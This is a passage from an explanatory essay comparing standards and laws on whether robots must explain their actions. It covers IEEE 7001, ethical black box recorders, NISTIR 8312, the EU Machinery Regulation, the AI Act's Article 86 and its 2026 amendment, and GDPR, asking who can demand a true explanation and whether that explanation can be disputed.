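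Bystanders get less explanation than users. The scale for bystanders starts with a robot that identifies itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Winfield and colleagues mention no level at which a bystander can ask for a reason. Emily Ackerman might have argued that she was a user, since the standard's definition includes people who have "only a brief interaction" with a system.

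The standard may also have little influence on designers. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems, and only ten said they were likely to provide level 3. Of the 22 they interviewed, 18 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see. One software engineer with 30 years' experience couldn't tell how to judge even level 1, because it doesn't specify who the users are or what they need to know. Most of these people worked on software, and the interviews took place in late 2021, before the standard came out, so the findings are weak evidence about robot makers today. The engineer's objection still applies to any product.

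### The ethical black box

The scale for accident investigators covers what a robot records, and each level includes those below it. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions to the log, in a standard format. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. Level 4 would be hard to meet truthfully for the imaginary home robot, because its network has no labelled reasons to record.

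Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed such a recorder in 2017 and called it an *ethical black box* because they believed it would be irresponsible to deploy robots without one. In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues describe it as a passive device, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores data securely for use after an accident and makes no ethical decisions. The Robohub post *The infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, from the project that drafted the IEEE standard, argued that operating an autonomous system without a recorder should be illegal.

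A recorder lets investigators check a robot's account of its actions, or its maker's account. On Forbes Avenue, it could have shown where the robot's map placed the waiting point and where the robot calculated that it was. If the map placed the point behind the ramp, the robot must have misjudged its position. If the map placed it on the ramp, investigators would also have needed the company's records of how it made the map to learn whether somebody had put the point there on purpose.

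Logs are hard to read, so Kunze and colleagues propose letting investigators question them in ordinary language. Their system would work in three steps:

1. It matches the people, objects and events in the question to entries in a *knowledge graph*, a network of recorded facts.
2. A neural network picks out the relevant part of the graph.
3. A language model turns those facts into an answer.

In an example invented by Kunze and colleagues, a robot arm has injured somebody. The investigator learns that the robot was working alone, that a person entered its workspace at 10:29, and that it detected unusual forces on its arm at 10:34. The investigator can check each of these events against the log. An answer about why the arm kept moving would be harder to check. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily guarantee that the language model reasons properly from the facts it receives.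 They report no trial, so they haven't shown that investigators would find the causes of accidents more often, or sooner, with this system.

### Four principles from the US standards institute

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in September 2021, is more direct about truth. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) accept that not every system needs to explain itself, and propose four principles for those that do.

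| Principle | What the system must do | Closest view of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | None, since any account will do |
| Meaningful | Make the explanation understandable to its intended audience | Giving reasons as people do, and correcting the listener's picture of the task |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect the reason for the output, or the process behind it | Reporting how the robot really decided |
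| Knowledge limits | Operate only in conditions it was designed for, and only when confident enough | None of the five, but it should help people calibrate their trust |

Phillips and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy the first two principles with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced its output. The third principle requires the explanation to reflect that process accurately. An explanation can do this even when the decision was wrong, and it can be short, leaving out details only an expert would need.

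The fourth principle concerns when a system should decline to answer. For example, a program that identifies birds should say that it found no bird when given a photograph of an apple. A hospital robot that misreads labels in sunlight would similarly have to recognise the sunlight and withhold its report.

None of the principles requires a system to respond when someone disputes its explanation or to justify its action by citing a norm. They are also only proposals, and when the report came out, researchers were still developing ways to measure whether an explanation is accurate.

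### The EU Machinery Regulation

The strongest legal requirement for robots in particular is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. Machines put on the market before that date under the old directive can stay on sale.

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures, facial expressions or movement, and to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, such as "what it is going to do and why".

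The clause is one of seven ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Another is leaving enough room for operators' bodies to move. The clause concerns planned actions, so a robot that announced its next move but couldn't answer questions afterwards might satisfy it. It requires the communication to be comprehensible but doesn't mention accuracy. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close as it can.

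An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The regulation uses a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone in a zone where the machine puts them at risk. Ackerman might have counted as an exposed person, but the duty to communicate reasons is owed only to operators.

The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving" either, so lawyers could argue over whether the clause covers a robot whose network learned everything before it left the factory. The regulation may not cover some home robots at all, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment.

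The annex also requires something similar to part of an ethical black box. Self-evolving machines must be able to record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Its purpose is "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements, and the clause gives an injured person no access to it.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

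Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or education. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

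April, the job applicant a hiring system ranked last because of her race, could use this right. The company might tell her that a program ranked the applicants, but cite her limited management experience instead of her race. It's uncertain whether that would be enough, because Article 86 doesn't expressly require the company to say what the program relied on. A court could well decide that an explanation that hides the real reason isn't meaningful.

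Most robots don't make decisions of this kind. A robot that interviewed and scored job applicants probably would, but one that stops on a kerb ramp or breaks a cup does not.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties.

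The amendment's other main change, which may matter more for robots, was to move the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These are to correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 86 is not among them, so the Commission can do this without giving anyone a right to ask a robot for its reasons.

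The amendment also narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, software that only assists users does not perform a safety function. A language model that answers questions about a robot would probably count as such software, even though a false answer could lead someone to step in front of the robot.

### Who must answer, and who can object

EU data protection law comes closest to giving people a right to a true answer and a right to dispute the decision. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. In many cases, Article 22 also lets people contest such decisions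 and have a human review them. These rights apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

| Text | Binding? | Who gets an answer to "why"? | Must it be true? | Can they dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | No | Users, if the maker chooses level 3 | Yes | No provision |
| NISTIR 8312 | No | The system's intended audience | Yes | No provision |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Operators, before the action | Not stated | No provision |
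| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | People affected by certain high-risk decisions | Not stated | They can complain to an authority if the Act is breached |
| GDPR | Yes | People subject to certain automated decisions | Yes, according to the court | They can often contest the decision |

The binding rules on contested decisions were written for matters such as loans and jobs, where an organisation decides something about a person and has time to reply. A robot's movements seldom fit that description. If a delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user on a European kerb ramp in February 2027, she would probably have no right under any of these rules to be told why or to dispute the explanation. Those who think a robot's account should survive challenge would want her to be able to do both.

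She could still report the robot to the national authority that supervises machinery. Under Article 45 of the Machinery Regulation, if the authority finds that a machine is a risk to people's safety, it must make the company remove the risk or withdraw the machine, even if the machine meets every requirement in the annex. That might get the robot off the ramp, but only if the authority took up her case, and the company could fix the problem without telling her why the robot had stopped there.
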